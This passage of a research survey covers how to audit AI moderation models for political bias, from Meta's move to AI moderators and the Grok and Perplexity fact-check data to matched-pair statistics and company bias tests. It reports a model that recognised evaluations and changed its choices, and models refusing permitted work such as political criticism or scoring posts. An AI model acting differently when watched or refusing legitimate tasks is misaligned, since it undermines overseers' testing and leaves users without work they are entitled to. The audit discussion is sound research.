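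The sentences also have no independently correct answers, because Fasching and Lelkes counted a sentence as hateful based on how they had built it. Their hostile phrases included "are too sensitive" and "are always whining about their rights". When aimed at "woke people", these are ordinary political insults that many platforms would leave up. The groups also included Nazis and racists, so "All Nazis are evil" counts as hate speech in this test. A system that scores higher is stricter, but it may be making more mistakes.

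Real posts contain irony, coded language and context that such sentences lack. The general models all date from 2024, so the size of the disagreements may be different now. The researchers are extending the work by comparing the systems' judgments with people's, which would at least show which systems differ most from public opinion.

### Meta's change of moderators

In 2026 Meta began the largest known handover of moderation from people to language models. On 19 March, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps over the next few years and rely less on the outside vendors that supply human moderators for enforcement. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of these vendors. Meta said that it would deploy each system only after that system had consistently outperformed current methods,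 and that people would still play a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

In the early results listed in the announcement, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The other examples concerned scams, stolen accounts and impersonation. None involved political speech, where violations are usually harder to distinguish from harmless posts.

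By June, the change was happening faster than "the next few years" had suggested. Language models had already taken over about half of human review requests, and Meta planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a *Financial Times* report. The 90% is a share of review requests for those types of content, although the headline of Hutchinson's article applies it to staff.

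Meta had trained the models on past decisions by human reviewers, which included decisions on appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The models may therefore have inherited any political leaning the reviewers had. Meta had also been using Google's Gemini for moderation and told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Fasching and Lelkes found large differences between systems, so the switch could have changed which political posts were left up, although Meta said its Community Standards would stay the same.

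Some employees objected to the pace. In June, one insider said that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and had too little oversight. Others complained that Meta lacked adequate ways to measure the models' performance, which Meta denied. In November, employees told the *Guardian* that the systems handled nuance poorly, particularly in languages other than English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that some moderation teams had lost half their staff.

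The November accounts also raised political concerns, with some staff suggesting that opaque AI systems could obscure contentious decisions, according to bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). Outside monitors reported a surge in account restrictions around political events in Brazil, Turkey, the United States and elsewhere. One of them, Repro Uncensored, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month.

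That rise is large enough to justify an investigation, but it is weak evidence of political bias. A monitoring group's count can grow because more people know where to report a takedown, or because more accounts post about a disputed subject. The totals don't separate the left from the right, or decisions by models from decisions by people. The period also includes more than two months before the March announcement. The employees can see failures that outsiders can't, but they mostly described a system that makes too many mistakes, not one that favours a side.

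Meta replied that everyone on its platforms is subject to the same rules and that claims of enforcement based on "political affiliation or advocacy" are baseless. It added that in its latest tests the newer systems made 13% fewer enforcement mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both figures had already appeared in the June reports, so they may not describe how the systems performed in November.

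### Why an average error rate can't settle the matter

Meta's figures could be accurate even if the newer systems had a serious political bias. The 13% is a relative reduction, so if people made 1,000 wrongful removals in some period, the newer systems would make 870 on the same posts. In this invented example, nearly all the mistakes concern posts unrelated to politics.

| Wrongful removals | Human reviewers | AI systems |
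|---|---|---|
| Non-political posts | 950 | 770 |
| Left-wing posts | 25 | 20 |
| Right-wing posts | 25 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 870 |

The total falls by 13%, but wrongful removals of right-wing posts more than triple and those of left-wing posts fall by a fifth. Improvements in spotting scams or nudity could easily hide such a change, because political posts are a small part of what a platform moderates. The argument also holds with the sides swapped.

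The 10% increase in violations found has the same weakness. The additional violations might come equally from both sides or mostly from one. Even if most come from one side, the systems might only be catching violations that people used to miss, since neutral rules can produce unequal sanctions. To distinguish this from bias, an auditor would need to know how many violations each side posted as well as how many the systems caught.

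Meta regularly publishes its enforcement precision, the share of its enforcement actions that were correct. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. These averages don't show how the mistakes were divided between the left and the right. If Facebook took equal numbers of actions against each side, 91% overall could mean 91% for both, or 97% for one and 85% for the other, which would give one side five times as many mistaken actions.

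Precision also depends on who decides which actions were correct. According to Meta's *Precision metric*, people label a sample of its decisions, and when two reviewers disagree, a third breaks the tie. This helps catch slips and misreadings, but if the models have inherited a political leaning that most reviewers share, Meta would count the resulting mistakes as correct.

Meta says it evaluates models for fairness and compares their decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment, but its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports no results by political side. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, warned of inherent biases in the new models. They called for regular audits of actual performance and urged Meta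 to publish its test results. Those results could answer much of the question about political bias if they gave error rates for matched political posts rather than another overall average.

### Fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity

Outsiders can learn more about AI fact-checking on X, because users request the checks and the bots answer in public. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), who also studied Community Notes, collected all 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that users made to the Grok and Perplexity bots between February and September 2025. They report that these requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events.

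People who asked Grok for a fact-check were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans. Both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate.

The bots may have been right to rate Republican posts as less accurate. Professional fact-checkers, politically mixed panels and Community Notes raters had all reached similar conclusions in earlier studies, so it would be surprising if the two parties' posts were equally accurate in this period. But the difference in ratings doesn't measure how much less accurate Republican posts were, because users chose which posts to check.

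Users' choice of which posts to check could produce both patterns that the researchers found, even if the two parties' supporters were equally truthful and the bot made no mistakes. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that each party's supporters write 1,000 posts, of which 100 are false. Users ask the bot about 80 false and 40 accurate Republican posts, but about 40 false and 40 accurate Democratic posts. The bot would correctly rate 67% of the checked Republican posts and 50% of the checked Democratic posts as inaccurate. It would also receive more requests about Republican posts, 120 compared with 80.

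Two models that learned from similar text, or that search the same news sites, can also make the same political mistake, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent people. Grok's reputation for leaning right makes a shared left-wing bias somewhat less likely. But xAI changed Grok's instructions several times during those eight months, so the results combine versions of the bot that may have leaned differently.

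The two bots gave the same verdict on only 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and on 13.6% one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. If a platform removed every post its fact-checking bot rated false, switching from one bot to the other would reverse the outcome for about one in seven of these posts.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts.

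| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok bot with fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity bot with fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Fact-checkers with one another | 64.0% |

The fact-checkers disagreed with one another 36% of the time, so nobody could expect a bot to match them on every post. The two bots fell short of the human level by about ten and six percentage points, and the researchers found both shortfalls statistically significant. The difference between the bots is too small to rank them reliably from a sample of 100 posts.

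Like other agreement rates, these don't show whether the mistakes favor one political side. Some of the disagreement may not be political. A bot and a person can agree about the facts and still differ on whether a true but misleading claim counts as false. The bot may also answer within minutes of an event, before reliable reports exist.

Versions of Grok that the researchers reached through xAI's programming interface (API) did better than the bot on X. Their agreement with the fact-checkers did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. This suggests that the bot did worse at least partly because of its version, its instructions or the information it had when it answered, and less because of a fixed limitation of the underlying models. An auditor who tested only the API would have overrated the bot that people were using.

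This evidence is closer to moderation than a chatbot's opinions are, since the bots judged real users' posts. But a fact-check leaves the post up, and most platform rules don't forbid every false claim. To test whether Grok or Perplexity would be a biased moderator, researchers would have to give each a removal rule and equally false posts from both sides.

In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When participants knew that a verdict came from Grok, their responses divided along party lines, which did not happen with Perplexity. Some readers evidently treat the model's name as a party cue, whatever the verdict.

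### Refusals as indirect evidence

Auditors have studied chatbots' refusals more than their moderation decisions, partly because anyone can send a chatbot a request and see whether it refuses. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports how ten commercial models responded to seven requests related to political criticism. Meta funds the Board (Constantin, *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns*, 2026), and the models tested included at least one from Meta, as well as models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

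The requests concerned ten countries. Five (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities, and the monitoring group Freedom House rates them "not free". The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or don't enforce them. The researchers sent every request from an Australian internet address through Google's and Microsoft's commercial interfaces, which ran mostly on American servers. Thai or Saudi law is therefore not an obvious explanation for any refusals.

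The models refused 34% of requests for critical material, such as a flyer or a poem, about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The refusal rate for China was 45%, according to AEI's *Chilling Political Dissent*. If the researchers made the same number of requests about each country, the other four restrictive countries averaged about 31%, so China doesn't account for the whole gap. For example, Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III but not one criticising Thailand's king or China's leader, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026).

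The result depended on the task. The Oversight Board (2026) found that a country's restrictions made no difference to how often the models refused when asked for an opinion, such as whether someone should join a protest. But the models were more likely to say that people should not protest against the restrictive governments. That might reflect deference to those governments, or it might be sensible advice, because protesting is much more dangerous in Saudi Arabia than in Chile.

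The Board could not determine why the models refused. It suggested that the models might have absorbed biases from their training data, or that companies might have weighed the legal risks. With only ten countries, it is also hard to separate the effect of speech laws from other differences between the two groups, such as how much English-language satire about each government the models saw in training.

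Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) distinguish "hard censorship", in which a model declines or an error message replaces its answer, from "soft censorship", in which it answers but leaves out praise or allegations. A study that counts only refusals would miss soft censorship, such as a chatbot writing a flyer about a ruler but omitting every accusation of corruption.

The Board's findings, like other evidence from refusals, are only loosely relevant to the removal of users' posts. The restrictive governments include both a communist party and a conservative monarchy, so the gap isn't between left and right. The findings do suggest a specific hypothesis for an auditor to test, that a model would remove harmless criticism of the Thai or Chinese government more often than the same criticism of the British one.

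A one-time study also describes models only as they were when tested. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) instead describes a system that repeatedly tests models on more than 400 social issues. The system tracked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and OpenAI's moderation endpoint, as well as DeepSeek in English and Chinese, and could detect changes that the companies had not announced. The results for the endpoint are the most relevant to moderation because the endpoint judges text that other people wrote. Repeated testing can show when a change happened, but not whether a new model, a rewritten instruction or a separate filter caused it.

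### Languages and access routes

A chatbot's answer can depend on the language of the question. The Oversight Board asked its questions in English. In a separate study, published in *Nature* in May 2026, researchers at American universities questioned chatbots in several languages. When they asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it said that China is not generally considered one. When they asked in Chinese, it said that the answer depends on the definition of democracy. The researchers argue that models built in America can absorb a foreign government's influence from text in that country's language. However, ABC News reports that they found no evidence of governments deliberately trying to influence chatbots.

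This difference is in the chatbot's answers, not its refusal rate, and it doesn't concern the removal of posts. But a moderation model reads posts in many languages and may rely on the same knowledge to decide whether a claim is false. If that knowledge varies by language, the model could remove a post in Chinese as misinformation and leave up an exact translation in English. Meta says its newer systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, so an audit in English alone would leave most of those languages unexamined.

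Audit results also depend on how the auditor accesses the model. In the election study described earlier, Grok and GPT named a preferred candidate when accessed through their programming interfaces (APIs) but refused in their ordinary apps. The Grok bot on X agreed with fact-checkers less often than the API versions did. The Board's researchers used Google's and Microsoft's interfaces, so users of the model developers' own apps might see different refusal rates. Each access route can add its own instructions, filters and search tools. A platform's moderation system also includes the platform's policy in the prompt and may use a model with further training, so testing an app or a public API is not a reliable substitute for testing that system.

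When a moderation model refuses to judge a post, the refusal can directly affect what happens to that post. Fasching and Lelkes found that Mistral Large often declined to score sentences containing slurs, although scoring them was its task. The platform's software then needs a default for posts without a verdict. Leaving them all up would miss violations among the hateful posts, while taking them all down would wrongly remove the harmless ones. If a model also refused more often to judge posts about some governments or parties than others, this default would treat critics of those governments or parties differently, even if the model never rated their posts as violations.

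## Testing a moderation model for political bias from the outside

An auditor can learn a good deal about a model's political bias just by sending it text and reading its responses. The methods for doing this differ mainly in how closely the test resembles deciding what to remove. Political questionnaires, which researchers have used widely, resemble it least.

### Political questionnaires

Civelli and colleagues placed their personas on an economic and a social axis using the Political Compass Test, which consists of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. To test a model, an auditor gives it each statement with the four options and records its choice.

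Many models don't choose an answer on the Political Compass test unless they are made to. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues gave the test to ten models without requiring a choice, and five of the models produced only one usable answer in total. Of 100 unusable answers the researchers examined, 95 emphasised that the model couldn't express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides. Most earlier studies had avoided this problem by ordering the model to choose. Röttger and colleagues tried several such orders, including one that added "or I will lose my job". GPT-4 hardly ever complied with any of them, while the Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. If a model stays neutral unless ordered to choose, the side it picks under orders is poor evidence of how it behaves otherwise.

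The answers also depend on trivial changes in wording. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion of each statement, instead of asking how it "perceived" the statement, its economic score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. This shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. Across ten phrasings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements. But both GPT-3.5 and the other model in this experiment stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant every time, so the direction of the lean was much more stable than its size.

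*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the questionnaire on roughly this ground, citing a finding by the researcher David Rozado that different questionnaires put models on the same side. But questionnaires don't always agree with other kinds of test. For the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, combined three questionnaires with three measures of what models write:

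- how closely their wording matched that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress
- whether their policy recommendations leaned left or right
- how warmly they described 290 public figures

All four methods put chatbots left of centre on average. Base models, which have had no chat training, came out centrist on the questionnaires and mildly left-leaning on the other methods. Rozado suspects that base models answer questionnaires too incoherently for a lean to show.

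The other measures also have faults, which Rozado calls calibration biases. Phrases that Democrats favour in Congress, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday English than phrases that Republicans favour, such as "balanced budget". He averages the four methods into a single ranking of chatbots, but acknowledges that a different mixture might change the ranking.

The more serious problem with using questionnaires to audit moderation is that they don't involve removing anything. Röttger and colleagues recommend tests that match how people will use the model, and claims limited to that use. A platform that wants to know what a model will flag should therefore test it by having it flag posts. Questionnaires are still useful as a quick warning. If a model's answers to identically worded questions change sharply after an update, that is a reason to rerun a moderation test.

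### Matched pairs

In a matched-pair test, the auditor gives the model two posts that differ only in political side and compares the decisions. The method is simple to describe, but most of the work lies in making the pairs fair:

1. Fix the rule. The prompt should contain the policy that the operator really uses, word for word, or failing that a published one.
2. Write the pairs, for example "Democrats are parasites" and "Republicans are parasites". Half should start from real attacks on Democrats and half from real attacks on Republicans, because an insult coined for one party may sound odd when aimed at the other. Some pairs should clearly break the rule, some should clearly comply, and many should be borderline.
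3. Have equal numbers of Democratic and Republican raters score the severity of the posts, with no rater seeing both halves of a pair. Keep the pairs whose halves get about the same average score when both parties count equally. Partisans may find insults to their own side harsher, but equal weights cancel this out if both sides do it to the same degree.
4. Vary the wording of the posts and of the prompt, in case the result depends on one phrase.
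5. Submit every post in a new session, so that the model never sees its twin, and repeat each one several times.

Suppose a model makes the following decisions on 500 pairs.

| | Flags the attack on Republicans | Leaves it up |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the attack on Democrats | 200 | 40 |
| Leaves it up | 20 | 240 |

It flags 240 attacks on Democrats (48%) and 220 attacks on Republicans (44%), a gap of 4 percentage points. The 440 pairs that it treated alike contribute nothing to the gap, which comes entirely from the 40 pairs where it flagged only the attack on Democrats and the 20 where it flagged only the attack on Republicans. Writing b for the 40, c for the 20 and n for the 500:

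- gap = (b − c) / n = 20 / 500 = 0.04
- standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √59.2 / 500 = 0.0154
- 95% interval = 0.04 ± 1.96 × 0.0154, or about 1 to 7 points

McNemar's test checks whether 60 split decisions could easily have fallen 40 to 20 by chance if each was equally likely to go either way. The statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c) = 400 / 60 = 6.67, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. An unbiased model would produce a split this uneven about once in a hundred tests.

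Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the auditor had used 500 attacks on Democrats and 500 unrelated attacks on Republicans, the same flag rates would give an interval of about −2 to 10 points, so the apparent bias could be due to chance.

A 4-point gap can also hide a larger one. Suppose that half of the pairs break the rule and half don't, and that the model's decisions divide like this:

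| | Attacks on Democrats flagged | Attacks on Republicans flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 250 pairs that break the rule | 205 (82%) | 205 (82%) |
| 250 pairs that don't | 35 (14%) | 15 (6%) |

The model catches violations equally well on both sides, and the whole gap comes from wrongful removals. Someone who criticises Democrats within the rules is more than twice as likely to have a post removed as someone who says the same about Republicans. The overall gap alone doesn't show this, so pairs of posts that break the rules and pairs that don't need separate totals.

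Auditors can easily make such results look more certain than they are. Running each of the 500 pairs ten times and counting the runs as 5,000 pairs would raise McNemar's statistic from 6.67 to 66.7 without adding any new posts. It is better to average the ten runs for each post and analyse the 500 pairs of averages. Treating reworded versions of the same post as independent also overstates certainty. If the 500 pairs are 50 insults in ten wordings each, and results for wordings of the same insult correlate at 0.3, the variance of the gap grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The interval then widens to about −2 to 10 points and includes zero.

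Detecting a small bias takes many pairs. If the model treats the two items differently in 12% of pairs, as in this example, an auditor needs about 590 independent pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 4 points, and about 9,400 for a gap of 1 point. A small test that finds no bias is therefore only weak evidence that the model is unbiased.

The choice of what to vary also matters, because a model could pass one test and fail another. The auditor can swap the party under attack or, as in the party-cue experiment on Austrian policy statements, keep the text the same and swap the author's stated party.

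Another possible problem is that some models can tell when someone is testing them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the conversations from one of its automated audits, Anthropic found signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 had recognised a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure for the earlier Claude Opus 5 was 32%. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much the recognition changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Those audits covered misbehaviour in general, and a single post with a policy attached looks much more like routine work. But a stilted sentence with a party's name slotted in might reveal the test, which is another reason to start from real posts.

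### Pairs with no mirror image

Some political posts have no fair counterpart on the other side. "Republicans tried to overturn the 2020 election" becomes a different factual claim when "Democrats" replaces "Republicans", and a misinformation rule should treat true and false claims differently. Insults are also hard to match, because the words partisans use have histories. "MAGA cultist" refers to one movement and one leader, and no insult for Democrats is quite equivalent.

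In other cases, the two sides disagree about whether the two posts in a pair match. One post might call abortion murder and the other might say that abortion bans murder women. The sentences have a similar form, but which accusation a reader considers fair depends on their view of abortion. If Democratic and Republican raters each insist that the other side's post is far worse, rewording won't help, because the pair contains the dispute the auditor was trying to hold constant.

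Discarding all such pairs keeps the test clean but limits it to generic abuse, so a model could pass while being badly biased on election fraud, abortion or gender identity, the subjects people complain about most loudly. A rougher method works for some of these subjects. The auditor collects false claims that help each side, has a politically balanced panel rate how false and how harmful they are, and compares the model's decisions on groups of claims with similar ratings. Appel and colleagues did something similar, showing people different false headlines that favoured each party. This method is less precise than pairing and only as fair as the selection of claims, so its results belong in a separate table from those of the true pairs.

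### Whose judgments the model matches

Matched pairs show whether a model treats the two sides alike, but auditors need a different test to see whether its decisions about what counts as a violation are closer to those of people on the left or on the right.

The auditor has panels of left-wing and right-wing raters apply the same written rule to a large set of posts, and records each panel's majority decision. The two majorities agree on most posts, so those posts can't show whether the model favors one side. On the rest, the auditor counts how often the model's decision matches each panel's.

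The raw count is misleading if one panel is stricter. Suppose that on 1,000 posts, a majority of the left panel would flag 400 and a majority of the right panel would flag 300, with 240 in common. That leaves 160 posts that only the left would flag and 60 that only the right would. Now take two models whose decisions don't depend on politics, a strict one that flags 70% of each group of disputed posts and a lenient one that flags 30%.

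| | Strict model | Lenient model |
|---|---|---|
| Flags among the 160 posts only the left would flag | 112 | 48 |
| Flags among the 60 posts only the right would flag | 42 | 18 |
| Decisions that match the left's majority | 130 of 220 (59%) | 90 of 220 (41%) |

The strict model appears to lean left and the lenient one right, although they differ only in their threshold. In most of the experiments on the public, people on the left wanted more content removed, so a strict model will usually look left-wing on this test.

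To correct for it, the auditor compares the panels at equal flag rates. For each panel, the auditor ranks the posts by the share of its raters who would flag them and counts the top 350 as flagged. Both panels then flag the same number of posts, so the number that only the left flags must equal the number that only the right flags, say 100 of each. The strict model flags 70 of each kind. It matches the left on the 70 left-only posts that it flags and on the 30 right-only posts that it leaves up, which makes 100 out of 200, or half. The lenient model also scores half. A model that flagged 65 of the left-only posts and 35 of the right-only ones would match the left 65% of the time, and its strictness couldn't explain that. When comparing several models that produce scores, the auditor should also set their cut-offs so that they all flag the same share of posts.

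The uncorrected figure is still worth publishing beside the corrected one, because users live with a model's strictness as well as its lean.

Small panels can also hide a model's lean. With five raters a side, the left and right majorities will differ on some posts by luck. Those posts involve no real disagreement for the model to take a side in, so they pull the corrected result towards 50%. The auditor can measure this noise by splitting the left panel in two at random and counting how often the halves disagree. If they disagree nearly as often as the left and right panels do, the panels are too small.

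### Using the model's confidence

A yes-or-no decision doesn't show whether a model barely flagged a post or was nearly certain. In *Are you sure?*, Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025) propose using a model's confidence to find out whose judgments it represents badly.

Their method builds on the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a predicted probability is from the truth, where lower is better. If a model gives a post a probability p of being hateful, its Brier score is (1 − p)² when the label is "hateful" and p² when the label is "not hateful". The researchers calculate the model's score against one rater's label and subtract its score against the majority's label. They call the difference the conformity delta.

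When the rater agrees with the majority, the delta is zero. When the majority calls a post hateful and the rater doesn't, the delta is p² − (1 − p)², which simplifies to 2p − 1, where p is the model's probability that the post is hateful. If p is 95%, the delta is 0.9, meaning that the model's prediction is much closer to the majority's label than to the rater's. At 60% the delta is 0.2, and at 30% it is −0.4, because the prediction is now closer to the rater's label.

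Urbinati and colleagues applied this to 11 models (eight purpose-built classifiers and three general language models), using two sets of posts whose raters had given their gender and ethnicity. For each group of raters, they counted how many deltas were negative, zero or positive and measured how far this mix differed from the mix for all raters. They conclude that the models represent non-white raters less well, and that accuracy scores don't show this.

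The evidence is mixed. On one dataset, the figures for non-white raters diverged more in almost every model, but on the other, non-white men's diverged least in ten of the 11. The claim that confidence and accuracy are unrelated is based on a t-test, which compares averages and doesn't measure correlation. Sorting the deltas by sign also discards the confidence that the method was meant to use, because with two labels the sign depends only on whether p is above or below one half. A second analysis avoids this problem because it groups raters by the full spread of their deltas.

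The study didn't ask about politics, but an auditor could replace its groups with left-wing and right-wing raters and keep the size of each delta. Confidence is probably even more useful in matched pairs. Suppose a model gives attacks on Democrats an average score of 0.65 and equivalent attacks on Republicans 0.55, with little variation. At a cut-off of 0.5 it flags nearly all of both, and a test of its decisions finds no bias. An auditor who records the scores can see that if the operator raised the cut-off to 0.6, most of the attacks on Republicans would stay up while most of those on Democrats would still come down.

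The method needs probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. For those models, the auditor can run each post many times and use the share of runs in which the model flags it. This measure is cruder because a model that flags a post in all 20 runs may be barely over its threshold or far beyond it.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI test their chatbots

The best-known matched-pair tests come from companies checking their own chatbots. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. In one pair, for example, one request is to argue for Democratic healthcare policy and the other is to argue for Republican healthcare policy. A second model grades the answers, mainly on even-handedness, meaning whether both requests get equally helpful and detailed answers. A pair should score badly if one side gets three careful paragraphs and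 the other a few bullet points. The grader also checks for refusals and whether the answers acknowledge opposing views.

In November 2025, the even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic treats the first four as roughly equal.

Anthropic's newer models score higher. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives 98.3%, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5, both without a system prompt. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The improvement came mainly from requests for humorous stories and for arguments meant to persuade the user. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model was slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

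Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 and two smaller models a score of 99% for even-handedness in a 14 October post on the US midterm elections, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site found no pair count, grader or margin of error for that result. It ran its own test on the two smaller Claude models with 36 pairs of mirrored prompts. A judge from another company rated between 34 and 36 of the pairs even-handed. This is encouraging but imprecise, since even 36 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

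OpenAI uses a different design. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each topic that run from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to charged conservative wording. A grader model scores each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
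- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without good reason

In OpenAI's October 2025 results, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107, and the company reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models were less objective on charged liberal questions than on charged conservative ones. A search found no newer figures from OpenAI for this test.

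OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The company acknowledges that the rate is low partly because few people ask slanted political questions. If one response in 100 concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

Neither test shows how a model would moderate. Writing equally good essays for both parties shows that a chatbot can serve both kinds of user, but a moderator applies a rule to a stranger's post. It can make errors that the essays don't reveal, such as treating "fascist" as ordinary rhetoric and "communist" as a slur. Refusing is a fault in a chatbot, while a moderator that flags nothing is useless even though it treats both parties equally. None of the companies' measures counts missed violations or wrongful removals.

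The instructions also differ. On Anthropic's own app, the system prompt includes an instruction for Claude to be even-handed, but a platform that builds on the model can replace that prompt with its own policy, which needn't set the same standard.

An even-handedness score also doesn't show which side a model favours. If 98.3% is the share of pairs that passed, about 23 of the 1,350 failed. The score would be the same whether all 23 favoured the left or they split roughly evenly between left and right. The McNemar calculation can distinguish these cases, and companies could easily publish the two counts it needs.

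### When one model grades another

Both companies rely on a model to grade the answers, because there are too many for people to read. In its November 2025 test, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade itself and its competitors. To check the result, it repeated some of the grading with other models. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise.

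This shows that the models graded consistently, but they could still share a bias and be wrong. They also disagreed in the remaining 8% of cases, which is large compared with the 3 points that separated the top four chatbots. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. For example, a user who asked for a persuasive essay and got a polite summary might consider that a refusal.

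Graders also seem too forgiving of refusals on ethical grounds. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, compared two model graders with people who had rated chatbots' answers on the website Chatbot Arena. The models rated these refusals significantly more favourably than the people did. The study found no such difference for refusals on technical grounds, such as a lack of current data. If a chatbot declined one party's requests as harmful more often than the other's, a grader like these might rate those refusals too favourably, and the audit could miss the bias.

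A matched-pair test of moderation avoids this problem because its outcome is a decision to flag or not, and counting decisions needs no grader. The problem returns if the auditor uses a model to prepare the material, for example to check that the two halves of each pair are equivalent. In the 500-pair example, a checking model that shares the tested model's lean might judge some attacks on Democrats to be worse than their twins and reject those pairs as unequal. If it rejects 20 of the 40 pairs in which the tested model flagged only the attack on Democrats, 480 pairs remain, with 20 split decisions in each direction. The measured gap is then zero, so the biased model passes.

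Model graders are cheap enough to be worth keeping, and they may be fine for sorting posts by topic or catching typing errors. When a judgment could be political, the auditor should first have Democrats and Republicans grade a sample, then count the model grader's mistakes separately for each side.

### A test that includes working moderators

All these methods judge a model against an ideal or against members of the public. A platform deciding whether to replace its reviewers needs to know whether the model is more biased than they are, so both have to judge the same political posts. The pieces for such a test already exist, and an auditor could assemble them as follows:

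1. Choose one written rule and prepare several hundred matched pairs, with equal numbers of Democratic and Republican raters checking that the halves are equivalent. Add a separate set of disputed claims that have no mirror image.
2. Recruit new panels of Democrats and Republicans to apply the rule. The raters who checked the pairs shouldn't serve on them, because they have already thought about how severe the posts are.
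3. Recruit working moderators who apply similar rules every day, and give them the same training on this one as they would get at work.
4. Mix the pairs with ordinary posts, and show each person only one half of any pair. Someone who saw both would notice the point of the exercise and make the two decisions match.
5. Give the model the same rule and posts, in new sessions and with the settings that the platform uses.
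6. Decide on the analysis before collecting the data. Average the individual decisions of people and models instead of taking majority votes, because voting can magnify a shared lean.
7. Keep some pairs secret, so that a developer can't train a model to pass, and rerun the test after every update.

The results might look like this, with invented figures for everyone but the model from the earlier example.

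| | Attacks on Democrats flagged | Attacks on Republicans flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 44% | 4 points |
| Working moderators | 46% | 40% | 6 points |
| Democratic panel | 58% | 46% | 12 points |
| Republican panel | 36% | 42% | −6 points |

Each panel protects its own side, and the Democrats are stricter overall. Averaging the panels with equal weight gives 47% and 44%, a gap of 3 points. The model's decisions are therefore close to those a balanced group of partisans would make, and the moderators' decisions are slightly further from them. Without the panels, an auditor would know only that the model and the moderators lean in the same direction.

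A test of ordinary size couldn't support the claim that the model is less biased than the moderators. Suppose 60 moderators judge 50 attacks on each party, and their true biases have a standard deviation of 10 points. Their average gap of 6 points then has a margin of error of about 3.6 points. The model's gap is 2 points smaller and has a margin of 3, so the difference between the two gaps has a margin of almost 5. Detecting a true difference of 2 points would take roughly ten times as many pairs and moderators. A test with 500 pairs and 60 moderators could still reveal a difference of 7 or 8 points, which should stop a platform from switching if the model were the more biased.

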